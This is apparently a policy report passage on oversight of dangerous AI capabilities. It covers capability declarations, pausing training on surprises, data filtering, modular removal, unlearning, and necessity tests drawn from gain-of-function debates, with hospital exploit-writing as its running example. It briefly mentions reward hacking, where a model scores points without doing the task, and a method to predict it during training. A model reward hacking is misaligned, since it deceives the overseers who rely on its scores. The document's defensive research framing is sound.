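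The CNIL's optional items are more useful, and a rule on dangerous capabilities would have to make them compulsory and require developers to state how capable the model will be. The developer in the running example might declare that its model will write working exploits for known flaws in common hospital software, will not be able to attack a fully updated browser, and will succeed in no more than a certain share of attempts on a named test. Such a declaration is useful to a reviewer because it can turn out to be wrong.

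Anthropic's Firefox experiment illustrates how this would work. Before training Mythos Preview, the company could have taken the two exploits that Opus 4.6 produced, allowed for a tenfold improvement, and declared a ceiling of 20, which would have looked cautious. The finished model produced 181 exploits, about nine times that ceiling, so everyone would have known that something unexpected had happened.

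Developers would be tempted to protect themselves by listing every dangerous capability they could think of and setting the ceilings very high. Having to justify the need should discourage this, because for each listed capability the developer would have to explain who needed it at that level and why nothing less dangerous would do. A developer that declared too little would face an interruption when the model exceeded its ceiling. Developers would therefore have a reason to make their declarations as accurate as they could, but only if reviewers refused weak justifications.

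A promise to exclude a capability by design is useful only if the developer can keep it. If models that get better at repairing vulnerabilities also get better at exploiting them, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, it may be difficult to exclude one skill and keep the other.

### What to declare at each stage

Developers learn more about a model as they build it, so it makes little sense to demand a full declaration at the start. They could instead make one declaration at each of four points, updating the earlier ones each time.

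| Stage | What the developer could declare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Which dangerous material it is including or leaving out, and a rough forecast from smaller models | Ordinary code and text also teach relevant skills |
| Choosing the training tasks | Every kind of task that rewards a dangerous action, the purpose of each, and a ceiling for each capability | Harmless tasks can improve dangerous skills |
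| Testing during training | The level so far and a revised ceiling | A capability can grow quickly between tests |
| Final testing | The level reached, how hard the testers tried, and what they could not rule out | Users may get more out of the model than testers did |

The first declaration would be the vaguest, because a developer can't say what a model will learn from millions of ordinary programs, even if it can say whether the training data includes attackers' manuals. Developers can begin to forecast the results of later stages, though. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning.

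Training tasks are the best place for a detailed declaration. Reinforcement learning requires a grader for every task, so the developer must have a list, in some form, of what it rewards before training starts. Such a declaration would have covered OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5.3-Codex to find flaws.

The developer can also look for by-products at this stage, with little compute, by letting the pretrained model attempt a dangerous task many times and checking whether it ever succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, models that did better over many attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better after it. If a model writes a working exploit once in a thousand attempts, the developer should expect that training it on difficult programming could make success much more common.

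The check would miss some things, because training can also bring out methods that the earlier model did not use. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and found that 12.7% of the later answers used an approach absent from the earlier model's 16 attempts at the same question. More attempts would presumably have turned up some of these approaches, but not necessarily all.

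How often a developer tests a model during training matters a great deal. Some evaluators tested an early development version of Mythos Preview and found it very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, but according to Epoch AI, the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A developer that tested only the early version would have badly underestimated the final model, although the early result was high enough to justify testing again soon.

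Signs inside a model may give an earlier warning of a capability than its behaviour does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, points out that the mechanism behind a capability sometimes forms before the model shows the capability in tests. The survey also describes a method for predicting reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score points without doing the task properly, from measurements taken during training. Given one case that will lead to reward hacking and one that will not, the method ranks them correctly about 82% of the time, which makes it useful as a warning but too unreliable to be the only one.

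A developer also needs to know how a model's test scores relate to what people can do with it. Studies that measure this uplift directly, by giving volunteers a model and seeing how much more they can do, may take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past studies to estimate how changes in public test scores translate into changes in harmful uplift, then applying the result to new models. If the relationship holds, a developer could roughly estimate a model's uplift while still training it. So far this is only a proposal, and the relationship might not hold for a model that can do something its predecessors could not.

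Final tests are the most informative, but they still leave gaps. OpenAI used three kinds of test on GPT-5.3-Codex and explained what each one misses. Hacking challenges test isolated skills along planned routes. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI's simulated networks were more realistic, but they lacked active defenders and the clutter of a network in everyday use. The company therefore considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating, and it applied the safeguards for that rating as a precaution. It is acceptable for a developer to declare that it cannot rule out a capability, provided that it then treats the capability as present and justifies it.

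Results also depend on how hard the testers try. With simple tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems on a software repair test, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A declared capability level therefore means little unless the developer also says what tools, time and computing power the testers gave the model.

### What a surprise should trigger

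The 2026 US policy on pathogen research requires researchers to stop and report when an experiment turns out to be riskier than expected. An AI developer could have the same duty when a model exceeds a declared ceiling, shows an ability the developer promised to exclude, or acquires a dangerous capability that was not on the list. The developer would pause training, secure the weights and stop staff from using the model for ordinary work. Testers would keep working on the model to find out how strong the capability was and which part of the training had produced it. Within a day, the developer would send the reviewer the test results and its best guess at the cause.

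The developer would then have to justify keeping the capability, just as if it had planned it. If it couldn't, it could return to a version saved before the capability appeared and change the training tasks, or try to remove the capability. A developer can delete a model's weights as thoroughly as a virologist can destroy samples of a virus accidentally made more contagious. But it will have spent a great deal of money on the weights, and will be strongly tempted to look for a reason to keep whatever the model has learned. The reviewer should ask what the capability is for and ignore how much the training cost.

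A model that slightly exceeds a declared ceiling should not have to trigger a halt in training. Test scores vary from one attempt to the next, and such a strict rule would lead developers to set very high ceilings. The pathogen policy sets its tightest deadline for work that may have entered the banned class, and an AI rule could make a similar distinction. A small excess on a declared capability might require only a report and a new forecast, while the developer would have to stop the run for an undeclared capability or one far above its ceiling. Pausing is expensive but feasible, as OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed.

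The duty to report would have to continue after release, since users often discover capabilities that testers missed. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then restrict the capability or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can only warn people. Developers who intend to publish weights should therefore have to leave more room for error in their final tests.

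An AI rule should not copy the pathogen policy's penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected danger. If developers were penalised for every wrong forecast, they would make their forecasts as vague as possible. The rule should instead penalise developers that don't run the tests or that hide the results. A developer that declares a ceiling of 20 exploits, tests the model every week and stops at 25 would have complied, even though its forecast was wrong. A developer that never ran the test should not be able to claim surprise as a defence.

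## Can a dangerous capability be left out of a model?

Developers can leave some specialised knowledge, such as virology, out of a model without much harm to its other abilities, at least in the fairly small models that researchers have tested. Hacking is harder to leave out, because a model that is good at programming can work out much of it unaided.

A reviewer can refuse a single capability only if the developer can still build a useful model without it. Suppose the developer in the running example fails to justify exploit-writing. If it can drop the exploit tasks and still produce a model that repairs hospital software well, defenders lose fairly little from the refusal. But if every model that is good enough at repairs also writes exploits, the reviewer has to approve or refuse the whole model, and the developer will want to talk about everything else the model can do.

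### Filtering documents before training

The simplest method is to remove documents about the dangerous subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms taken from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the others, 8.42% of the total. A more careful version, which they used only for the last stage of pretraining, passed the suspicious documents to a small language model that cleared about half of them. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% as much computing power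 as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. One question asks which mutations kept appearing when H5N1 became airborne in a mammal, which the disputed ferret experiments were designed to find out. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of later training, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had. But enough later training can restore an omitted ability, however the developer left it out.

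These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing would have got a quarter right. The filtered models could also answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with access to a search engine might look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits the uplift in such cases.

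In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every training document for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold, and replaced them with other documents. The model's score on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

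This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because even the unfiltered model scored barely above chance and so had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to define what to delete. In a preliminary test on documents written by a language model, one classifier recognised the harmful ones best. But when they added that classifier to their filter for real documents, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling.

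Some developers already filter their data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Companies give outsiders few details for judging such efforts. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune. A developer that told a reviewer it had filtered its data would need to disclose what it deleted, how much, and how it tested the result.

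Filtering is easier when the data comes with reliable labels. The model Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences instead of words. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), and left out viruses that infect humans. They could filter by species, whereas a web page about a virus may not be labelled. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) used viral sequences to test how a compressed version of Evo 2 handled DNA outside its training data. The exclusion presumably makes Evo 2 less useful for vaccine research, but should matter much less to people studying crops or inherited diseases.

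### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents wastes a lot of good text. A report on the war in Syria might contain two sentences about a disease, and a filter has to either keep those sentences or delete the whole report. If it keeps them, the model may still learn from them, because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

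In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. They trained a small classifier to mark tokens related to the capability they wanted to leave out. The classifier had to look at the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the marked tokens with a blank marker, so the model could not read them either.

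Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous capabilities worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

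One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose medical training tokens they had replaced with blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. It did not need to know much medicine to tell that a question was about something unfamiliar. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

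Marking tokens accurately is the main difficulty. Mistakes make the filter much less effective, though Rathi and Radford found that a developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by deleting more text. Deleting more text also removes more of the neighbouring subject, so a developer who wants to remove virology has to decide how much ordinary biology to risk losing.

### Removing part of the network

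No one can get dangerous knowledge from a filtered model, including vaccine researchers who may have a good reason to want it. Training a second, unfiltered model for them would be very expensive. Developers could instead train one model and confine the dangerous knowledge to a part they can remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a pretraining method for leaving a dangerous capability out of a model. Text about the dangerous subject changes only a designated group of weights, because a step called selective gradient masking blocks the adjustments the text would otherwise make to the rest of the model. The training procedure switches the designated weights off whenever the model reads other text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero.

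*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes one model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. Removing a module had about the same effect as leaving that subject out of the training data. A developer that wanted five versions of a model could get them all from one training run.

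The method slightly reduces a model's general ability. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues' model did as well on the topics it was meant to keep as an ordinary model trained with 94% of the computing power. A filtered model did as well as one trained with 96%. Roland and colleagues also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others, and the modular models performed much like the filtered ones.

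Developers can also add removable parts to an existing mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many small networks called experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to three such models. Training on dangerous text changed only the new experts, while training on ordinary text taught the original experts to work without them, so the dangerous knowledge in the original experts faded. They then removed the new experts. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad test of general knowledge by less than three points.

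### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a finished model's weights so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. One well-known method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text and is designed to preserve its response to everything else. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model. But dangerous and ordinary knowledge share many weights, so unlearning can damage useful abilities and often hides the dangerous knowledge without removing it.

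Jin and colleagues compared their method with nine kinds of unlearning. The best of these lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1%, but ordinary later training raised it back to 78.3%. The score of the model with its experts removed rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. An organisation that adapts an unlearned model to its own work could therefore accidentally restore much of the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford also found that unlearning was the less durable method, by a factor of about ten for their largest models.

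Unlearning is still a useful addition to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related technique, circuit breaking, made models worse at using dangerous information given to them in a question, which filtering alone could not do. But a developer that relied only on unlearning should not be able to tell a reviewer that the capability was gone.

### Leaving out the training tasks

In the running example, a reviewer who refused exploit-writing would most naturally ask the developer to drop the tasks that reward it. Anthropic has tried something close to this with large models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks.

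Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, which is stronger at cybersecurity. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful requests for the tests, so the results show what the models could do rather than what users could get from them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
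| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Average success in multi-stage attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when training both Opus models, yet the newer one produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits and almost fifty times as many complete exploits for Chrome's engine. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, but did so for every model. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability. Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber, produced no complete exploits for Chrome's engine, which is consistent with that explanation.

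Leaving out the tasks may have limited Opus 5's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. It found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but completed far fewer exploits, even though it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of other abilities. The gap does not seem to be specific to Mythos 5, because Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports.

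However, these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from leaving out cyber tasks. The models differ in other ways, and Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the earlier Mythos Preview for hacking either. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on exploit tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills while training Opus 4.7. That model was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but also less capable in general.

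The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller difference when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The model took over a small company network in eight of ten attempts, a success rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. On a network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but was less consistent than the Mythos models. The institute builds these networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who patiently uses those weaknesses may not need to write a difficult new exploit, so a model that is worse at writing exploits is not necessarily much safer. The networks had no active defenders, and the institute drew conclusions only about small, weakly protected companies.

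The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees a wider trend of attack skills emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If so, developers can reduce a model's hacking skills somewhat by leaving the relevant tasks out of training, but they can keep those skills low only by making the model less capable in general.

Avoiding cyber tasks did not stop Opus 5 from being useful. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software tasks, and beat every other model Anthropic compared it with. The developer in the running example could therefore probably drop its exploit tasks and still have a very good model for repairing software, but it could not promise that the model would be unable to attack.

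### Why pathogen knowledge is easier to separate than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because a model can get that knowledge only from a small set of documents. For example, nobody can deduce from general biology exactly which mutations a virus acquired in a particular laboratory. If the filter removes the papers that report those mutations, and everything that quotes those papers, the model will probably not know what the mutations were.

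Hacking depends less on isolated facts of this kind. Suppose a program sets aside room for 20 characters and then accepts 30. A programmer has to understand where the extra characters go to fix the mistake, and an attacker starts from the same understanding. Even if developers deleted attackers' manuals from the training data, the model could still learn this from millions of ordinary programs, bug reports and repairs, which can't be deleted without ruining its ability to program.

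The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains than to narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined, and says it is an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other. It is also unclear whether a model can learn a dangerous capability entirely from data that passed a filter.

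Jin and colleagues removed both biology and cyber knowledge from all three of their models with little change in general ability, and Roland and colleagues made a removable module for cybersecurity. These results seem to contradict the contrast between biology and cybersecurity, but they rest mostly on tests of what a model has read. Jin and colleagues measured cyber knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted research papers. A model could lose the name of an attack and still work out how to carry it out from the code it is given.

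Biological capabilities in large models are also harder to isolate than the filtering experiments suggest. Opus 5 did significantly better than Opus 4.8, and about as well as Mythos 5, on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological risk. Some of these tests involve designing RNA sequences or predicting how altered virus shells will behave, which takes more than remembering facts. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, because it is hard to rule this out. It concluded from further evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area and that Opus 5 did not reach its threshold for novel weapons.

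The better distinction, then, is probably between specific facts and general skills. Biology looks easier to filter because more of the danger lies in specific facts. But making a biological weapon takes both, so a filter can remove only part of the help a model can give. That part may shrink as models get better at reasoning and searching. O'Brien has warned on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

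This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that their filter became more effective as models grew. They measured how well a model handles a subject mostly missing from its training data, with no outside help. O'Brien is worried about people who supply the missing material, and about models capable enough to use it. A larger filtered model could fall further behind an unfiltered one on a closed-book test and still be more dangerous than a smaller model when it has the right documents.

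### What a reviewer could ask for

A reviewer who is not convinced that a general-purpose model needs detailed virology could ask the developer to filter it out of the training data, and could reasonably expect the model to know much less about it as a result. For exploit-writing, the reviewer could ask the developer to drop exploit tasks from training and set a lower cap on how capable the finished model may be at writing exploits. If general improvements still pushed the model over the cap, the developer would have to justify building a model so good at programming, or settle for a weaker or narrower one.

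Developers will often have an interest in saying that a dangerous capability can't be separated from useful ones, because then they can defend the whole model instead of its most dangerous part, so reviewers should ask for evidence. A developer could train two small models, one with the disputed material and one without, as Chen and colleagues did, and measure how much leaving it out weakens both the dangerous ability and related abilities. For exploit-writing, the developer would need to use models that can already program fairly well, and test them on real programs as well as multiple-choice questions. The results might not carry over perfectly to a much larger model, but they would be better evidence than the developer's unsupported claim.

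The reviewer also has to ask early, because a developer can filter its data or build in removable modules only before pretraining, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. If the reviewer first sees the plan when reinforcement learning is about to start, the developer can still drop tasks, try unlearning or, with some kinds of model, move the knowledge into new experts, but filtering the data would mean retraining the model from scratch.

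## Showing that nothing less dangerous would serve

A developer can usually show that somebody would find a dangerous capability useful. Passing the necessity test is harder, and the result depends heavily on how the developer describes its aim. The developer in the running example would probably fail if it wanted to give an exploit-writing model to ordinary hospital security staff, but it might pass if the model were for a few specialists with an unusually hard problem.

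### The test in four steps

The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) is a guide for officials proposing laws that limit the right to data protection, such as a law that makes airlines hand over passenger records.

Officials who follow the guide first describe the measure and identify the rights it would limit. They then define the problem it should solve and choose the least intrusive option that is effective. If they cannot show that the measure is necessary, they should drop or change it without weighing its benefits against its harms.

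An AI developer could follow nearly the same procedure for a dangerous capability:

1. State the aim precisely, and show that the problem is real.
2. Show that the capability would achieve the aim.
3. List the less dangerous means, including combinations of them.
4. Show, with evidence, why each one falls short.

The evidence has to concern the specific problem the capability is meant to solve. In 2011, the European Commission supported a proposal on passenger records by citing a figure of 14,000 criminal offences per 100,000 people. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this figure covered all crimes, while the proposal was about terrorism and serious international crime. A developer would make the same mistake if it justified a dangerous capability by citing the total number of cyberattacks on hospitals, when most of the attackers had used stolen passwords and the capability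 would not stop them.

Under the EDPS guide, an alternative counts if it is real and "comparably effective", which makes the test harder to pass than P3CO's version. Being less convenient or more expensive is not enough to rule out an alternative, because officials weigh any savings later, when they consider proportionality. So an AI developer could not reject a narrow model at this stage just because it would cost more to train. But a narrow model too expensive for any hospital to ever use would hardly be a real alternative.

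The EU's Court of Justice applied the test in its 2010 *Schecke* ruling. EU rules required governments to publish online the name of everyone who received certain farm subsidies and how much each person got. The rules had the legitimate aim of letting the public see how the EU spent its money. But lawmakers had not considered publishing fewer names, for example based on how often people received aid, for how long, or how much. The court concluded that less intrusive measures could "still contribute effectively" to the aim, without requiring proof that a shorter list would work just as well.

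When the Commission rewrote the rules, the EDPS asked it to be clearer about the aim. The farmers' names were indispensable if the public was supposed to check on the farmers, but the need for names was less obvious if the public was only supposed to check on the EU institutions that paid them.

### The dispute over bird flu

Scientists have argued most thoroughly about alternatives to the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took their standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, an experiment should produce results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that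 Lipsitch and his co-authors accept that such codes were written for research on human subjects, but argue that the same reasoning applies to other risky research.

Lipsitch and Galvani listed many safer methods. Researchers could test whether a single protein from a bird virus sticks to human receptors, use viruses that cannot replicate, or compare the genes of bird and human strains. They could also alter seasonal flu viruses while keeping the surface proteins to which people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani also listed alternatives to studying transmission, such as developing a vaccine against all types of flu or speeding up vaccine production.

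They also doubted that the contested experiments would achieve their aim, which is the second step of the test. Supporters hoped that health officials would look for the same mutations in wild birds. But the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and mutations that helped the engineered H5N1 viruses bind to human receptors did not do so in more recent strains. Surveillance was also slow. Most of the bird H5N1 sequences added to one major database between 2008 and 2013 were more than eight months old when they became public. And when another bird flu, H7N9, showed much stronger warning signs than any list of mutations could provide, most of China's live bird markets stayed open.

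Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the ferret experiments, replied in *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues, 2014), a debate between five scientists. He said that comparing genes or building computer models can suggest which mutations matter but will very rarely prove that they cause a change in the virus. He thought alternatives could be very useful but could "never replace" the contested experiments.

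Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) made the same argument more fully in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*. Transmissibility is a complex trait that nobody can predict from a virus's genes or from tests on cells. If a virus has never spread among people, there are no outbreaks to study, so the only way to be certain that it could spread between mammals is to do the experiment. They said the ferret experiments had established that H5N1 had this potential, and that this made preparing for a pandemic more urgent.

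Both sides could be right, because they wanted to know different things. Casadevall and colleagues wanted to know for certain whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, while Lipsitch and Galvani were asking how best to protect people from flu, for which a less certain answer may be good enough. David Relman, another participant in the 2014 debate, said that some alternatives "may be slightly less informative, but are much less risky".

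P3CO favoured Fouchier's side, because a safer method counted as an alternative only if it answered "the same question". Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, doubted that any experiment would fail this criterion, since changing the method nearly always changes the question a little. The government's advisers had suggested a looser test, which would count a method that gave "the same or very similar information". Evans wanted reviewers to go further and consider any reasonable experiment that served the same aims.

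An analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific during the US funding pause suggests how much this matters. Evans reports that Gryphon found the contested methods uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Other methods were therefore available for most of the goals, but not all.

Evans thought the case for need was stronger for some research on MERS, a coronavirus that often kills people. Scientists wanted to adapt the virus so that it would cause a similar disease in laboratory animals, which they could then use for further experiments. But in the 2014 debate, Lipsitch suggested that researchers might be able to modify the animal instead of the virus, as they had done for meningococcal disease. Michael Imperiale suggested, as a compromise, doing the same experiment but building in a genetic feature that stops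 the virus from replicating outside the laboratory.

Scientists still disagree about what the flu experiments achieved. Paul Duprex said in 2014 that they had already identified mutations useful for making vaccines and for surveillance. But *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee et al., 2017) argued that the expected benefits had yet to appear, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari et al., 2022) said that nobody had adequately verified them. This gap is serious because reviewers who approve an experiment as necessary should want to know later whether it delivered the promised benefits. The U.S. Government has since dropped P3CO's test of alternatives, so reviewers may not collect much more evidence of this kind.

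### Does the developer need a model that writes exploits?

The developer in the running example could describe its aim in at least three ways, and could choose whichever one leads to the answer it wants.

| Stated aim | Possible alternatives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Produce working exploits for hospital software | Almost none, because the aim already includes the capability | The developer passes automatically |
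| Help hospital staff work out which reported flaws attackers could use, and repair those first | Security tools, narrower models, existing models | Depends on the evidence |
| Protect hospitals from cyberattack | All of these, plus better passwords, backups and staff training | The developer almost certainly fails |

The second description is the fairest because it defines what should improve for the hospitals but not how, in enough detail for a reviewer to compare different methods. The third is so broad that hardly any single tool could pass, and it would rule out some that hospitals badly need.

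The developer next has to show that exploit-writing would achieve the aim. If the model writes a working exploit for a flaw, the staff know the flaw is dangerous. If it fails, they learn much less, because a better attacker might succeed. Staff who ignored every flaw the model could not exploit might end up less safe than before.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the June announcement of a set of tools for defenders, says that they now have more flaws than they can deal with and that patching is the bottleneck. This helps the developer's case if staff are short of time and need to know where to start, but weakens it if they already know which flaws are dangerous and cannot switch off the machines to repair them. The developer could find out by giving the model to security teams at some hospitals while teams at others keep their existing tools. After three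 months, independent testers could try to break into both groups' systems.

The next step is to consider the alternatives, starting with conventional security tools. Scanners compare a hospital's software with lists of known flaws, and some public lists show which flaws attackers are already using. These tools miss unknown flaws, and scanners produce many of the reports that overwhelm the staff. But the hospital could combine them with regular updates and hire a few experts to test its defences. The EDPS tells officials to consider implementing existing measures properly before they propose new ones. By that standard, if a hospital has not installed last year's updates, its security problems are poor evidence that anyone needs a new exploit-writing model.

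A narrow model might only rank reported flaws by how likely attackers are to use them. It could learn from records of past attacks and would never have to write an exploit. It would probably do worse on new kinds of flaw, but the developer could build a small version fairly cheaply and measure how much worse.

The most serious alternative is a model that finds and repairs flaws but isn't trained to exploit them. It might still pick up some of that skill, since programming and hacking are hard to separate. However, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that triggering a flaw is much easier than using it for an attack. They tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine with ExploitBench, which divides exploit-writing into 16 abilities. All the models could reach or trigger the flaws. With the same tools, only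 Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choice in the engine, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

A hospital could therefore use a weaker model to trigger each reported flaw on a test copy of its software, which would rule out many false alarms. But triggering a flaw does not show that an attacker could do harm with it. Suppose this check reduces 10,000 reports to 300, and the staff can repair 300 flaws in a month. The hospital then does not need exploits. If 4,000 reports remain, the developer has a reasonable argument for a model that can write them.

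Finally, the hospital might be able to use an existing model. OpenAI offers vetted defenders both GPT-5.5, a general model, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for advanced security work. The specialised version scored only slightly higher at reproducing known flaws (85.6%, compared with 81.8%), but about one and a half times as high at turning them into working exploits (39.5%, compared with about 26%). OpenAI still says that GPT-5.5 is "the right starting point" for most defenders.

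That weakens the developer's case, because it suggests that most defenders do not need the extra skill at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 is dangerous too, since it exploited about a quarter of the flaws, but a hospital can use it without anyone building another dangerous model. The developer would have to show that hospitals cannot get access to GPT-5.5, or that it does badly on their software.

On this evidence, the developer has not shown that ordinary hospital staff need its model. It might have a better case for specialists who test old medical equipment. Suppose a hospital owns scanners whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody will repair the software. The only defence is to disconnect a scanner from the network, which delays patients' results, so the hospital has good reason to disconnect only the scanners that an attacker could take over. Triggering a flaw would not show which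 scanners those are. If the existing models fail on this equipment, the ability to write exploits may be necessary.

Even then, the developer would have shown a need only for exploits against certain scanners. The EDPS applies the test to each part of a measure separately, so one part can be necessary when another is not. A developer that could justify training a model to attack old scanners would still have to justify training it to attack browsers or phones.

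### Giving defenders a head start

Developers often argue that defenders must have a dangerous capability before attackers do. This can be a good argument for need, but it requires evidence that attackers will soon have something comparable and that defenders can use the time to become safer. If the capability is writing exploits, the developer must also show that defenders need it because finding and repairing flaws would not be enough.

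OpenAI has some evidence that models help defenders. Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, scanned more than 30,000 codebases in about three months, and human reviewers marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI does not say how many of these fixes depended on a working exploit, which a reviewer would most need to know.

A head start also helps little if nobody has time to use it. OpenAI cites research on widely used free software which found that in 94% of projects, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. These developers may already have more reports than they can read. H7N9 is a discouraging precedent because officials had plenty of warning and did little with it.

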